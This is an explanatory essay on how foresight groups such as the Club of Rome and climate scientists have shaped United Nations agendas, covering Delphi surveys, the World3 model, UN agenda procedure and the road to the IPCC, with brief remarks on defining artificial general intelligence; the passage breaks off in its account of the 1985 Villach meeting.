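# How foresight organizations have shaped intergovernmental agendas, and lessons for governing artificial general intelligence

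## Foresight groups, UN agendas and how influence is judged

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform decisions now, without claiming to predict which will happen. American strategists developed many of its methods during the Cold War to think through a nuclear conflict, and companies such as Shell later adopted them. From the late 1960s, peace researchers and activists used foresight to try to get governments to work together on dangers decades away. The United Nations was the obvious forum because nearly every state belongs to it.

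Some of the people who have tried to shape UN agendas work in foresight organizations. The best known is the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, businesspeople and officials formed in 1968. Another, the Millennium Project, is a think tank with contributors in many countries that has surveyed experts about artificial general intelligence. Other people belong to expert groups, in which specialists such as climate scientists or astronauts advise or press governments, whether or not governments appointed them. None of these groups has a vote at the UN, so they depend on a government or senior official to put forward their proposals, which makes their own influence hard to measure.

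### Scenarios, models and Delphi surveys

The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) reviews 79 articles and reports on how people do foresight. Expert panels, scenarios and Delphi surveys came up most often, usually in combination. An earlier review of 886 studies found that the average exercise used five or six methods.

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, usually presented alongside others. Scenario writers identify important but unpredictable forces, trace how they might develop, and ask how today's plans would fare. The School of International Futures' *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021) gives an example from South Africa in 1991 and 1992, when people feared that the end of apartheid might bring civil war or economic populism. A cross-party group developed scenarios for the next ten years, then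 used newspapers to promote the one it wanted, the "flight of the flamingo", in which sustainable policies led to inclusive growth and democracy. The exercise was meant to give rivals a shared picture to argue about, which did not require estimating how likely each scenario was.

Computer models allow the same kind of exploration with equations. The builders specify how quantities such as population, income and food supply depend on one another, choose starting values, and run the model forward. Then they change an assumption and run it again. For a 2018 study of farming up to 2050, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wrote three scenarios: business as usual, a move towards sustainability, and more divided societies. Its analysts ran these through two economic models, one of food and one of the whole economy, and adjusted the parameters until the results were consistent. This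 is a good check on whether a scenario is coherent, but much weaker evidence that it will happen, because both models depend on their builders' assumptions.

In a Delphi survey, organisers question a panel of experts repeatedly. Between rounds the experts see one another's answers and may revise their own. Take a made-up case, in which seven hydrologists estimate the year when a city's reservoir will first run dry:

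| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2032 | 2033 |
| B | 2035 | 2035 |
| C | 2036 | 2036 |
| D | 2040 | 2038 |
| E | 2045 | 2040 |
| F | 2050 | 2043 |
| G | 2070 | 2068 |

In round 1 the median (the middle answer of the seven) is 2040, and the middle five answers span 15 years, from 2035 to 2050. The average is 2044 because G's answer raises it; the median is less sensitive to one extreme view. The organisers send the answers and the reasons back without names. A has seen data on leaking pipes, and G assumes the city will build a desalination plant. D, E and F had not known about the leaks and move to earlier dates, so in round 2 the median is 2038 and the middle five answers span eight years.

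The numbers would look the same whether the panel learned something or D, E and F just disliked standing apart from the group. G could also turn out to be right if the plant is built, and a summary that gave only the median would leave out the survey's most useful finding, that the date depends on one decision by the city. The International Science Council's reviewers list similar strengths and weaknesses. The method can limit the influence of high-status participants, but it remains open to group effects, and people drop out between rounds. The reviewers also note that Delphi organisers often want opinions to converge, while scenario writers want to cover the range of disagreement.

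### Foresight, forecasting and scientific assessment

Forecasters make claims that events can prove wrong, such as a 30% chance of a ceasefire by June, and anyone can score their record once they have made enough of them. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* distinguishes forecasting by human judgment and quantitative prediction from both foresight and horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities.

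Foresight practitioners usually don't give probabilities, because they see the future as open and past data as a poor guide to it. In late 2021, for example, while COVID-19 was still spreading, the World Health Organization (WHO) began a series of online workshops on the future of infectious threats that used scenarios and horizon scanning instead of epidemiology. Sylvie Briand, who directed WHO's work on pandemic preparedness, explained that officials fix what went wrong after each outbreak, but the next one is usually something new.

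A scientific assessment is a review, written for governments, of what is known on a question. The experts who write it are accountable for the evidence and can cite the studies behind each claim. A foresight team cannot cite studies of 2060, so its authority rests on imagination, a wide mix of participants and named procedures that others can copy. Contributors to a UNESCO volume on anticipation, for instance, included poets and designers as well as academics and diplomats. This openness helps foresight spread from one agency to the next, but it also makes it easy for a sceptical diplomat to reply that the alarming future is only one of many.

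In practice the categories overlap. A Delphi panel that names a year is making a forecast, whatever its organisers call it, and climate assessments draw on modelled scenarios. In the 1970s, the artists and futurists John McHale and Magda Cordell McHale described forecasting, long-range planning and futures studies as intertwined in their work for the UN's training and research institute. The distinction still matters for influence, because governments can treat established scientific findings very differently from statements about what could happen.

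### How a matter reaches the United Nations

Most such proposals go to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. Agenda-setting here means getting an issue formally taken up by a body that can decide on it. This is easier than winning a decision and has its own procedure.

Under the General Assembly's rules (United Nations, 2025), any member state, the Secretary-General or any of the UN's other principal organs may propose an item for the regular yearly session. The Assembly can also decide at one session to put an item on the agenda of a later one. The proposer must attach an explanatory memorandum and, if possible, supporting documents or a draft resolution. Requests for supplementary items must arrive at least 30 days before the session opens. After that, only "important and urgent" items can be added, and only if a majority of those voting agree.

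The General Committee, made up of the Assembly's president, its 21 vice-presidents and the chairs of its six main committees, then considers each request. It recommends that the Assembly include the item, reject it or put it off to a later session. It may discuss the item's substance only as far as that bears on the recommendation. The Assembly makes the final decision.

One willing government, however small, is therefore enough to make the request, but a foresight organization cannot make it. Article 71 of the United Nations Charter lets the Economic and Social Council, a 54-member body under the Assembly's authority, consult non-governmental organizations on matters within its remit, but this gives them only a hearing. Foresight organizations therefore need a sponsor, meaning a government or senior official who formally carries the proposal into the institution. The Assembly's president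 is a weaker candidate than the title suggests. *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017) explains that the president serves a single year, has no vote and holds very little formal power, though the office can organise thematic debates and bring people together.

What happens after a matter arrives depends on which part of the UN has it.

| Body | Who decides | What it can do | Does it bind states? |
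|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 members; two-thirds of those voting on important questions, including the budget | Discuss almost anything within the Charter, recommend action, create subsidiary bodies | No, apart from internal matters such as each state's share of the budget |
| Security Council | 15 members; nine votes, with no veto from the five permanent members on matters of substance | Respond to threats to peace, including with sanctions | Yes, through its decisions |
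| Secretary-General | One official, whom the Assembly appoints on the Council's recommendation | Put items before the Assembly, alert the Council to threats to peace, report | No |
| Specialised agency, such as WHO, UNESCO or FAO | Its own member states, under its own founding agreement | Work within one field | Depends on that agreement |

An Assembly resolution that calls on states to do something is a recommendation that nobody can enforce, so delegates put great weight on wide agreement. According to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for students who simulate its debates, roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, meaning that no state asks for a vote. States may still have reservations, and can explain them afterwards. During drafting, one determined government can refuse consensus until the sponsors weaken a clause it dislikes, so they must choose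 between the clause and consensus.

The General Assembly approves the UN's budget and, under Article 22 of the UN Charter, can create whatever subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary, so it can set up a panel or committee by resolution. Campaigners who want a new specialised agency are asking for much more, because an agency of that kind requires a treaty among governments. Under Article 59 the UN can initiate the negotiations, but the states concerned have to conclude them.

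### Special sessions

Campaigners for a neglected cause often want a special session of the General Assembly, a separate meeting on one subject that heads of government may attend. Article 20 of the Charter requires the Secretary-General to convene one at the request of the Security Council or a majority of members, currently 97 states. A single state can also start the process by asking the Secretary-General, who then asks the others whether they agree. If a majority agrees within 30 days, the session must open within another 15 days. In principle, a session could therefore open about six weeks after one government requests it.

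It rarely works like that. The Assembly can also set a date for a special session, and Ruder and colleagues report that the Assembly mandated every special session from 1975 up to their 2017 edition. The session on corruption shows the usual pace. According to *Special session of the General Assembly against corruption*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the Assembly decided on 17 December 2018 to hold the session in the first half of 2021 and to have governments agree the political declaration by consensus in advance. The session, the thirty-second of its kind, closed in June 2021, according to the United Nations' *Speakers Call for Stronger Action to Prevent Misuse of Government Authority*. Governments therefore had two and a half years to bargain before the speeches.

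A special session's agenda initially contains only the items in the request, and adding others requires the approval of two-thirds of those voting. Emergency special sessions can open within 24 hours and are meant for cases where a veto stops the Security Council from acting on a threat to peace.

### Four stages

It helps to separate four things that campaigners tend to run together when they report success.

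1. **Attention.** Diplomats and officials discuss the matter in speeches, reports and side meetings. Nobody has to do anything.
2. **Formal agenda item.** A body with the power to decide takes the matter up under its own rules.
3. **Adopted text.** Governments agree on a resolution, a declaration or a treaty.
4. **Standing body.** A committee, panel, office or agency carries on after the meeting ends, with a mandate, meaning formal authority and tasks that governments have given it.

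An issue can stall at any stage, as pandemics did. School of International Futures notes that many foresight exercises before 2020 had named them as a key issue, and that governments failed to sustain attention or build the implications into policy. The stages can also happen in a different order, since a Secretary-General can appoint advisers on a subject before any Assembly item exists. Reaching the last stage doesn't necessarily mean the danger has lessened, because a standing body can meet for decades while the problem gets worse.

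### Judging influence

There is little evidence that foresight changes policy. In 2021 the UK Government Office for Science commissioned School of International Futures to study how governments build foresight into their work. The researchers looked at eight countries, held interviews and a workshop, and reported a "limited evidence base" on impact. Policy-makers said they valued foresight, but it was much harder to show that a piece of foresight work had directly caused a specific policy change, partly because any benefit tends to arrive long after the work is over. School of International Futures earns its income by advising organizations on foresight, so it had an incentive to find stronger evidence.

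The International Science Council's reviewers found the same gap, with only one study that formally evaluated a horizon scan. In that study, researchers returned to a 2009 list of 15 issues after ten years and judged that five had grown greatly in importance. The result is some evidence of how well the scanners chose issues, but not of whether any government acted because of the list.

Even the favourable examples are hard to interpret. The School of International Futures mentions that Singapore, which has long practised foresight in government, recovered from the global financial crisis faster and more fully than other nations. But Singapore also differs from other nations in its size, public finances and trade, so the comparison does not show whether foresight contributed to the recovery.

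A fair test of a group's influence on the UN has to ask three things.

One test of influence is whether the proposal existed before governments acted. A dated report or letter settles this, and rules out groups that claim credit only afterwards.

UN procedure produces documents that can help trace an idea from a foresight group to the agenda. An explanatory memorandum may cite the group, and the sponsor of the draft resolution may have worked with the group or borrowed its wording. A missing trail weakens a claim of influence but does not disprove it, because diplomats also pick up ideas in informal conversation.

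The hardest of the three questions is whether the outcome would probably have come anyway, and most claims of influence are weakest on it. Suppose a foresight group calls for a treaty on ocean noise in March, and in September a government proposes it in the group's own words. The shared wording suggests influence, but if the government's fisheries ministry had circulated a similar plan a year earlier, the group may have contributed little more than the wording. The same doubt arises if a disaster happened at the right moment or a powerful state had its own motives. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the group, so the answer is a judgment of likelihood. It should be based on what other pressures were present and what happened to similar proposals that lacked such a backer.

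The test probably undercounts influence that slowly changes what officials take for granted, because such changes leave few documents. Some scholars of foresight argue that a picture of the future matters because it gathers people around shared expectations. It is right to allow for this kind of influence, but too generous an allowance would credit any group that wrote a famous report with whatever followed. Theories of why experts sway governments, such as Peter Haas's work on epistemic communities (networks of experts who share knowledge and policy aims), become useful once there is some influence to explain.

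### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed definition. "Human ability" could mean that of a typical adult or of the best specialist in each field. Some people count a system as general once it passes enough tests, while others require it to do a wide range of real jobs with little supervision. AI systems are also far better than most people at some tasks and unreliable at others, so whether AGI has already arrived or is still years off can depend on which tasks are chosen. Companies and governments have money and obligations that depend on the answer.

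The need for a precise definition of AGI depends on the stage of governance. Diplomats can discuss AGI and put it on an agenda without defining it, and a declaration can leave the term vague on purpose. But a body with the power to inspect laboratories or license models would need a threshold that inspectors can check, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, though that measure is only loosely related to what the model can do.

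## Changing how a problem is seen: the Club of Rome and the limits to growth

Framing an issue means influencing what people think causes it, whose problem it is, and which remedies seem sensible. A group can do this without influencing decisions, and vice versa. For example, city officials who start blaming traffic jams on too many cars rather than too few roads may still build every road they had planned, but they will now consider a proposal for a congestion charge.

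The best-known foresight organization to gain influence this way is the Club of Rome. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), a book the Club commissioned, argued that population and industry could not keep growing on a finite planet. It sold hundreds of thousands of copies within months. The environment was already on the UN's agenda when the book appeared, though people sometimes credit the book with putting it there. The book's actual effects are harder to trace, and some came about because people disliked it.

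### How the Club began

In September 1965 Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist who had worked for Fiat in Latin America, gave a speech in Buenos Aires about the coming decade. The speech reached Alexander King, a British scientist who ran scientific affairs at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris body through which rich industrial countries compare and coordinate their economic policies. *‘Born in the corridors of the OECD’* (Schmelzer 2017) reconstructs its route from archives and memoirs. Dzhermen Gvishiani, a Soviet scientist, read the speech and sent it to Carroll Wilson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who sat on an OECD science committee. Wilson passed it to King's office.

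King and Peccei gathered about 30 scientists, economists and industrialists in Rome in April 1968. The Club of Rome has since called the meeting a "monumental flop". King's OECD colleague Erich Jantsch had written a background paper that the guests found too abstract and too controversial. A few of them agreed over dinner afterwards to spend a year educating themselves, and named their group after the city.

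That autumn the OECD held a week-long symposium on long-range forecasting and planning at Bellagio, on Lake Como. Jantsch edited the proceedings, and Peccei and Jay Forrester contributed to them. Forrester was an MIT engineer who modelled factories and cities as systems of feedback loops. Peccei, who was looking for a method, and Forrester, who would supply it, had therefore both taken part in an OECD meeting before the Club had a project.

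Schmelzer concludes that the Club was born within the OECD and took much of its early thinking from debates there. Melsted, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *The limits to growth and development*, think he overstates this. They trace the Club's concerns to Peccei's years of promoting private investment in Latin America, and point out that in his 1965 speech he talked about nuclear war, automation and the technology gap between Europe and the United States, and hardly mentioned population, scarcity or pollution. Their case is strong on where Peccei's ideas came from, but Schmelzer's matters more for explaining the Club's influence, because the OECD gave a private club its access to governments, and King later wrote that reaching decision-makers "was not difficult".

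The famous message came about partly by chance. At a meeting in Bern in June 1970, the Club had two proposals for studying the world's problems together. One came from the economist Hasan Özbekhan, but the Volkswagen Foundation had apparently refused to fund it. The other came from Forrester, whom Wilson had invited. *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026) reports that the foundation then gave $200,000 for Forrester's approach, and that a team under Dennis Meadows at MIT built the model. Melsted and colleagues report that its results startled many members.

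### How World3 works

The team's model, World3, simulates population, industrial output, food, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100, linking them through about a hundred causal relationships.

Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who grow up and have children. More factories produce more goods, and some of those goods are machines for more factories. Each loop has an opposing one, because people die and machines wear out, but in 1970 the growth loops were much stronger.

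The other links tie growth to physical limits. As industry uses up the richest ores, it must spend more of its capital to extract each tonne, which leaves less for replacing worn-out machines. Pollution shortens lives and cuts harvests. These effects also arrive late. A baby takes about 15 years to reach childbearing age, and a pollutant may take 20 years to cause a cancer. Meadows and colleagues compared this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only if the car goes slowly. In the model, population and industry grow past the level the planet can support before the warning signs appear, and then they fall.

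Some of the model's links were close to guesswork. Nobody had good worldwide data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so the team tried several curves. The model's overall behaviour barely changed, and they kept a cautious curve in which ten times the pollution does almost nothing and a hundred times does great harm. They argued that the structure of the feedback loops matters more than the numbers. That is reasonable if the question is whether growth ends in a peak and a fall, but it does little to help predict when the peak would come.

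### A resource that lasts 100 years

The intuition behind the book comes from arithmetic. If a country has 100 million tonnes of an ore and uses a constant 1 million tonnes a year, the ore will last 100 years.

Now let use grow by 3% a year. After *t* years the country uses e^(0.03t) million tonnes a year, and the total it has used by year *T* is (e^(0.03T) − 1) / 0.03 million tonnes. The ore runs out when that total reaches 100:

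- e^(0.03T) − 1 = 0.03 × 100 = 3
- e^(0.03T) = 4
- T = ln 4 / 0.03 ≈ 46 years

The country has used 27 million tonnes after 20 years and 77 million after 40, and it uses the last 23 million in about six more years. Doubling the reserves would make them last 65 years. Even five times the reserves would last only 92 years, less than the 100 years the original ore would last if use did not grow. Slowing growth to 1% a year would make the original ore last 69 years, longer than doubling the reserves would.

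Meadows and colleagues applied the same formula to 19 real resources. The estimated lifetime of reserves fell from 36 years to 21 for copper, from 31 to 20 for petroleum and from 11 to 9 for gold. Read as forecasts, these figures meant that the world would run out of gold by about 1980 and oil by about 1990.

The formula for how long each resource would last is arithmetically correct, but it assumes a fixed stock and steady growth in use, and neither held. "Known reserves" are what companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow when prices rise and geologists search for more. The team knew this, and their more detailed model of chromium, in which rising costs push buyers towards substitutes, gave 125 years, compared with 95 from the formula. But *The Limits to Growth* also printed a table listing a number of years for each resource, which readers would naturally take as the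 time left before it ran out.

### What the runs showed

The team ran World3 repeatedly, each time removing whatever had stopped growth the time before.

| What the modellers assumed | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| No change in behaviour; resources for 250 years at 1970 rates of use (the "standard run") | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| The same, plus recycling that cuts new material per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
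| The same, plus pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, plus doubled farm yields | Pollution |
| All of these, plus perfect voluntary birth control | Exhausted land, depleted resources and pollution together, before 2100 |
| Constant population from 1975 and constant industrial capital from 1990, with recycling, pollution control, soil care and longer-lasting goods | Deliberate policy; no collapse by 2100 |

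In the last run, average income settles at about three times the 1970 world average, or half the American level that year. Stabilising population alone failed because industry kept growing until resources ran short. A gentler version, with two-child families and no abrupt halt, was also stable if it began in 1975. When the team started the same policies in 2000, resources were badly depleted because the extra 25 years of growth had used about as much as the 1975 start would have used in 125 years.

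*The Limits to Growth* states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", but also that without major change, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century". The second statement is a conditional forecast, and the press dropped the condition. *Der Spiegel* called the study a computer's vision of doomsday.

### Criticisms of the model

The Club printed several objections that had reached the team before publication, along with its replies. Reviewers complained that the model treated the whole world as one place, with a single population, resource and class of pollutant, and left out borders, trade and politics. The Club conceded most of this, but answered that a simple world model still lets people test a policy change that would take decades to try in reality and might be ruinous.

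Economists criticized the evidence more harshly. William Nordhaus of Yale wrote in 1973 that Forrester's earlier model, which World3 refined, took none of its relationships from data. The MIT team did more to fit World3 to data, and it matched the main trends from 1900 to 1970. That is a weak test, because the team already knew those trends when they chose the model's curves.

The deepest objection concerned technology. World3 treats an improvement as a one-time change, so pollution per unit of output drops to a quarter of its previous level in 1975 and stays there. When a group at the University of Sussex reran the model in 1973 with small improvements every year, the collapse disappeared. Against this, Meadows and colleagues argued that each further gain costs more than the last. In their example of a sugar factory, removing all the organic waste from its water cost 100 times as much as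 removing 30%. The two sides disagreed about whether ingenuity can keep outpacing rising costs, and the model could not settle the question because each side had built its answer into the assumptions.

Later researchers compared the runs with what happened. In 2008 Graham Turner, a physicist at Australia's national science agency, found that data for 1970 to 2000 fitted the standard run better than the runs with sweeping new technology or deliberate stabilisation. In 2021 the sustainability analyst Gaya Herrington used newer data and an updated World3, and found that the runs with doubled resources and with sweeping new technology fitted best and the stabilised world fitted worst.

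These results, often taken as vindication, count against the claim that the model was simply wrong, but they provide very little evidence about collapse. The runs diverge only when growth ends, which in most of them happens in the first half of this century. Meadows and colleagues themselves said the model was valid only until growth stops. Some of the book's simpler extrapolations were also inaccurate. It projected about 7 billion people for 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion because birth rates fell faster than assumed.

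### Why the book did not cause the Stockholm conference

The UN Conference on the Human Environment, held in Stockholm in June 1972, was the first large UN meeting on the environment. If the Club had set the agenda of any intergovernmental meeting, it would most likely have been this one.

| Date | UN conference | Club of Rome |
|---|---|---|
| April 1968 | | First meeting, in Rome |
| December 1968 | General Assembly adopts resolution 2398, calling the conference on Sweden's initiative | |
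| February 1969 | Swedish government agrees to offer to host it | |
| March 1970 | 27-country Preparatory Committee first meets | |
| June 1970 | | Forrester offers his model, in Bern |
| March 1972 | | *The Limits to Growth* appears |
| June 1972 | Conference meets | |

The Assembly called the conference 18 months before the Club had a method and more than three years before it published its book. Sweden also shaped the contents of the conference. *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972*, a chapter in a history of the conference, describes how Sverker Åström, Sweden's ambassador to the UN, proposed a declaration, conventions on particular problems and a worldwide system for monitoring pollution, including carbon dioxide, at the preparatory committee's first session. A young Swedish diplomat worked discreetly inside the understaffed UN Secretariat, which asked every government for a national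 environmental report and received more than 80. Sweden had sponsored the issue at the start, and by the end of 1972 it had passed through every stage from gaining attention to having a standing body, the UN Environment Programme.

The book came out in March and was already famous by the time the Club presented it during the conference, though Mbewe and colleagues write that the presentation made it a sensation. It may well have brought reporters to Stockholm and given delegates something to argue about, but the conference would have met without it and probably produced much the same documents.

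There is some evidence that the idea of limits made Sweden's work harder. In 1970, while the MIT team was still building its model, Brazil and other developing countries feared that environmental protection would become an excuse to hold back their growth. Sweden sent a systems analyst, Lars Ingelstam, to help Brazil with its national report and to persuade suspicious officials that the conference was compatible with development. Brazil kept criticising the conference, but the boycott some Swedes feared did not happen. The final declaration said that environmental policies should not harm poor countries' development prospects, and it fell far short of calling for a worldwide halt to growth.

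### The people who knew one another

Some of the people around the book had a role in the UN's procedure, though the book itself did not. The clearest link is Carroll Wilson, who had passed Peccei's speech to King and brought Forrester to the Club. He was also a senior adviser to the leaders of the Stockholm conference.

In the summer of 1971 Wilson organised a three-week workshop near Stockholm, at which 30 atmospheric scientists from 14 countries wrote a joint report on human influence on the climate. He delivered a draft to the UN Secretariat by September, in time for the Preparatory Committee's third meeting, and delegates came to regard it as required reading. *The Limits to Growth* was far better known, but the workshop's report was more useful to the committee because specialists had written it for the committee's purposes and to its timetable.

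Maurice Strong, the Canadian former energy executive who ran the conference, asked the British economist Barbara Ward and the biologist René Dubos to write *Only One Earth* as its unofficial background report. Ward accepted that the planet is finite, but she gave the needs of the poor equal weight. In October 1974 she chaired a UN symposium at Cocoyoc, Mexico, whose declaration paired the "inner limits" of basic human needs with the "outer limits" of the planet. The Club later took up the same contrast in its 1979 report, *No Limits to Learning*, which moved from outer limits to people's capacity to understand and change.

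Peccei, Ward and Strong belonged to the same small circle of conferences and advisers. When the 1976 military coup in Argentina threatened a research foundation that the Club had supported, the foundation's leaders appealed to their international contacts, including Peccei and Strong. People in such a circle readily share terms and introductions, but it is hard to tell who influenced whom, since Ward had been writing about rich and poor countries for years before the Club existed.

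### The argument inside the OECD

The OECD existed to promote economic growth, yet Schmelzer's archival work shows that its officials took doubts about growth seriously. His sources include confidential memoranda by King and by Christopher Dow, who ran the OECD's economic work, from February and March 1972, around the time *The Limits to Growth* was published. King's science directorate sympathized with the critics of growth, while the economists defended growth. Emile van Lennep, the OECD's secretary-general, took a position between them. Nearly all his speeches in those years dealt with questions the debate had raised, and he attended the Club's 1976 meeting.

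The timing complicates the Club's apparent success in framing the problem. Van Lennep's predecessor, Thorkil Kristensen, issued a statement on the "problems of the modern society" in February 1969. By the end of that year the OECD had a paper on growth, environment and welfare, and early in 1970 it began setting up an environment committee. King helped start the Club while this was going on. To a large extent, then, the Club took up doubts that already existed inside the OECD, supported them with a computer model and a bestselling book, and brought them back to the OECD with public opinion behind them. That was still influence, because officials who are losing an internal argument can use this kind of outside support.

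In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, a vice-president of the European Commission, cited the MIT work in a letter to the Commission's president urging Europe to give up growth in national output as its goal. Mansholt became president himself weeks later and served for nine months, but he could not get member governments to accept his plan, and the Commission never adopted it.

The OECD responded with Interfutures, a study it began in 1976 and published in 1979 as *Facing the Future*. Japan had pressed for the study, and the French economist Jacques Lesourne directed it. Like the Club, his team looked decades ahead and used scenarios, but it disagreed with Meadows and colleagues, concluding that physical limits need not stop growth over the next half-century. It saw the main dangers as rigid institutions, protectionism and bad relations between rich and poor countries. The OECD might not have commissioned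 such an ambitious study without the Club's book, though the 1973 oil crisis was also an obvious reason to think about resources. Either way, the Club had helped make the long-term future a respectable subject for governments, though it had lost the argument about what that future would be like.

### The reply from poorer countries

The most politically forceful criticism came from Latin America and Africa, and it began before the book appeared. In mid-1971 Dennis Meadows presented World3 to about 20 Latin American scientists in Rio de Janeiro. They told him that two-thirds of humanity already lived with the kind of crisis he was projecting. They thought a stable world would freeze existing inequality. Carroll Wilson warned Peccei in February 1972 that the implications for poor countries were "very disturbing and generate great hostility", and that no rhetoric would help.

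The Executive Committee of the Club of Rome (1972) wrote at the back of *The Limits to Growth* that rich countries could justify their high living standards only if they used them as a base for sharing wealth more equally. This addition did not change the model. Léopold Senghor, Senegal's president, replied that the book's conclusions were a problem for the West, and that Africa needed "a minimum of growth".

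A group of researchers, mostly from Argentina, Brazil and Chile, built a rival model at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina. The Club paid for the feasibility study, and a Canadian development agency paid for most of the rest. Meadows's team at MIT had asked what would happen if trends continued. The Bariloche group instead described a world that met everyone's needs for food, housing, health care and education, then calculated whether it was feasible. They divided the world into four regions. In their model, if the policies began in 1980, Latin America would reach the goal in the early 1990s, Africa by 2010 and Asia by 2020, though Asia would need food imports.

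The Bariloche group's model had a weakness of its own, because the group assumed that a society without wasteful consumption would not harm its environment. But it offered poor countries something to vote for. Melsted and colleagues report that several UN bodies, including the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, adopted its central idea of "basic needs". The group probably deserves only a share of the credit, because the Cocoyoc declaration had made that idea central two years before the group's report. Still, the group's work left a more visible trace in UN programmes than the MIT study, which the group had set out to refute.

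Peccei also approached heads of government directly. In February 1974 he brought six of them, mostly from smaller countries, to an informal meeting in Salzburg with Club members. They endorsed a call for cooperation between nations. Two months later the General Assembly held a special session on raw materials and development, but Algeria had requested it in January, before the Salzburg meeting.

### From "limits" to "sustainable development"

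By 1980 the idea of limits to growth had little support in government. Poor countries took it as a refusal to let them grow. Ronald Reagan's presidential campaign attacked *Global 2000*, a gloomy study commissioned by President Carter, which people associated with the Club's American branch. Peccei died in March 1984. The Club carried on with a permanent secretariat, first in Paris, and has since written a letter about AGI, but it never regained its prominence.

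The subject moved to the UN in December 1983, when the General Assembly called for a special commission on the environment and development up to 2000 and beyond. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who had been Norway's prime minister and would be again, chaired it. Some of the old circle took part. Maurice Strong and Saburo Okita, a Japanese economist who had been one of the Club's early leaders, were members, and Jim MacNeill, who came from the OECD's environment directorate, ran the staff. The Club did not create the commission, which grew out of the UN Environment Programme's review of the ten years since Stockholm, but people who had lived through the argument over limits wrote its report.

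The Brundtland Commission's 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without making it impossible for future generations to meet theirs. This definition is closer to *The Limits to Growth* (1972) than the change of slogan suggests. Meadows and colleagues had wanted a world that was "sustainable without sudden and uncontrollable collapse" and could meet everyone's basic material needs, and they had proposed planning over at least the lifetime of a child born tomorrow.

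*The Limits to Growth* and the Brundtland report, *Our Common Future*, differed on how to reach sustainability. *The Limits to Growth* called for population and industrial capital to stop growing. It said society would have to approach that goal gradually, but warned that the longer growth continued, the fewer options would remain. *Our Common Future* said the limits came from current technology and social organisation, which people could improve, as well as from what the biosphere could absorb. It called for a new era of growth, at 3–4% a year in rich countries and more in poor ones, and said world industrial output might grow five- to tenfold before population levelled off.

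Rich and poor governments both accepted the new wording, as they never had the old. The Assembly welcomed the report that December, and it became the basis for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. But the new wording gave no clear way to test whether a country was complying. Under the old wording, anyone could have checked whether a country was holding its industrial capital constant, which no government wanted to do. By 1990 a finance minister could support sustainable development while budgeting for 3% growth.

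The two are compatible only if material use, energy use and pollution per unit of output fall fast enough to offset growth. The Brundtland report made a similar point, saying that growth in rich countries had to keep shifting towards activities that used less material and energy. But it attached no figure or date to this condition, and governments could adopt the goal without it.

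## Scientific assessment: how climate scientists' warnings led to the IPCC

The Brundtland Commission was vague about growth but fairly specific about climate, because it took its account of global warming almost entirely from a meeting of scientists at Villach, Austria, in October 1985. Those scientists gained their influence through scientific assessment. Within seven years of the meeting, governments had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body people have in mind when they call for an "IPCC for AI", and had signed a climate treaty. The scientists clearly contributed to this, but it is harder to say how much, because the IPCC owes its form largely to a US administration that did not want to act quickly.

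### Who the experts answer to

Experts have reviewed evidence for governments since the nineteenth century, when vaccination was a common subject. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, distinguishes two types of assessment that people often confuse. In an international assessment, scientific bodies or UN agencies invite scientists from several countries, who speak only for themselves. In an intergovernmental assessment, the members are states. Scientists still write the text, but governments nominate them, and the result needs the governments' acceptance.

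Suppose two countries share a polluted river. If an academy picks the hydrologists who study it and they blame the upstream country's factories, that country can reply that nobody consulted it. It can't easily say that if both governments nominated the hydrologists and accepted their report, but its officials will have had a chance to weaken the wording, for example by changing "factories" to "a range of sources".

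Until 1988 no large environmental assessment had been intergovernmental. The reviews of the ozone layer that preceded the 1985 ozone treaty were small, informal and run by scientists.

### What changed at Villach

Scientists wrote a joint report on human influence on the climate for the 1972 Stockholm conference. The first World Climate Conference, in 1979, asked only for more research. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) then sponsored a series of meetings at Villach. WMO is the UN agency for national weather services, and ICSU was a non-governmental federation that has since merged into the International Science Council.

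Eighty-nine scientists from 29 countries attended the 1985 meeting in a personal capacity. They concluded that global temperature would rise more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history. They asked the sponsors to create a small task force and, if necessary, to start considering a global convention.

In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) compared the 1985 Villach findings with earlier ones and found that the science had barely changed. This challenges the usual explanation for Villach's importance, that scientists finally reached a consensus there.

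| Review | Warming expected if carbon dioxide doubles | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Villach, 1980 | 1.5–4.5 °C | Cooperate on research; too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide |
| Villach, 1983 | 1.5–4 °C | More research on impacts |
| Background report for the 1985 meeting | 1.5–5.5 °C | Data on other gases too poor for decisions on limiting them |
| Villach, 1985 | 1.5–4.5 °C | Take warming into account in policy now; set up a task force; consider a convention |

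The US National Academy of Sciences had also given a range of 1.5–4.5 °C in 1979. The estimates therefore stayed much the same while the advice changed, and Franz looks for the reasons in who attended the meeting and what else was happening at the time.

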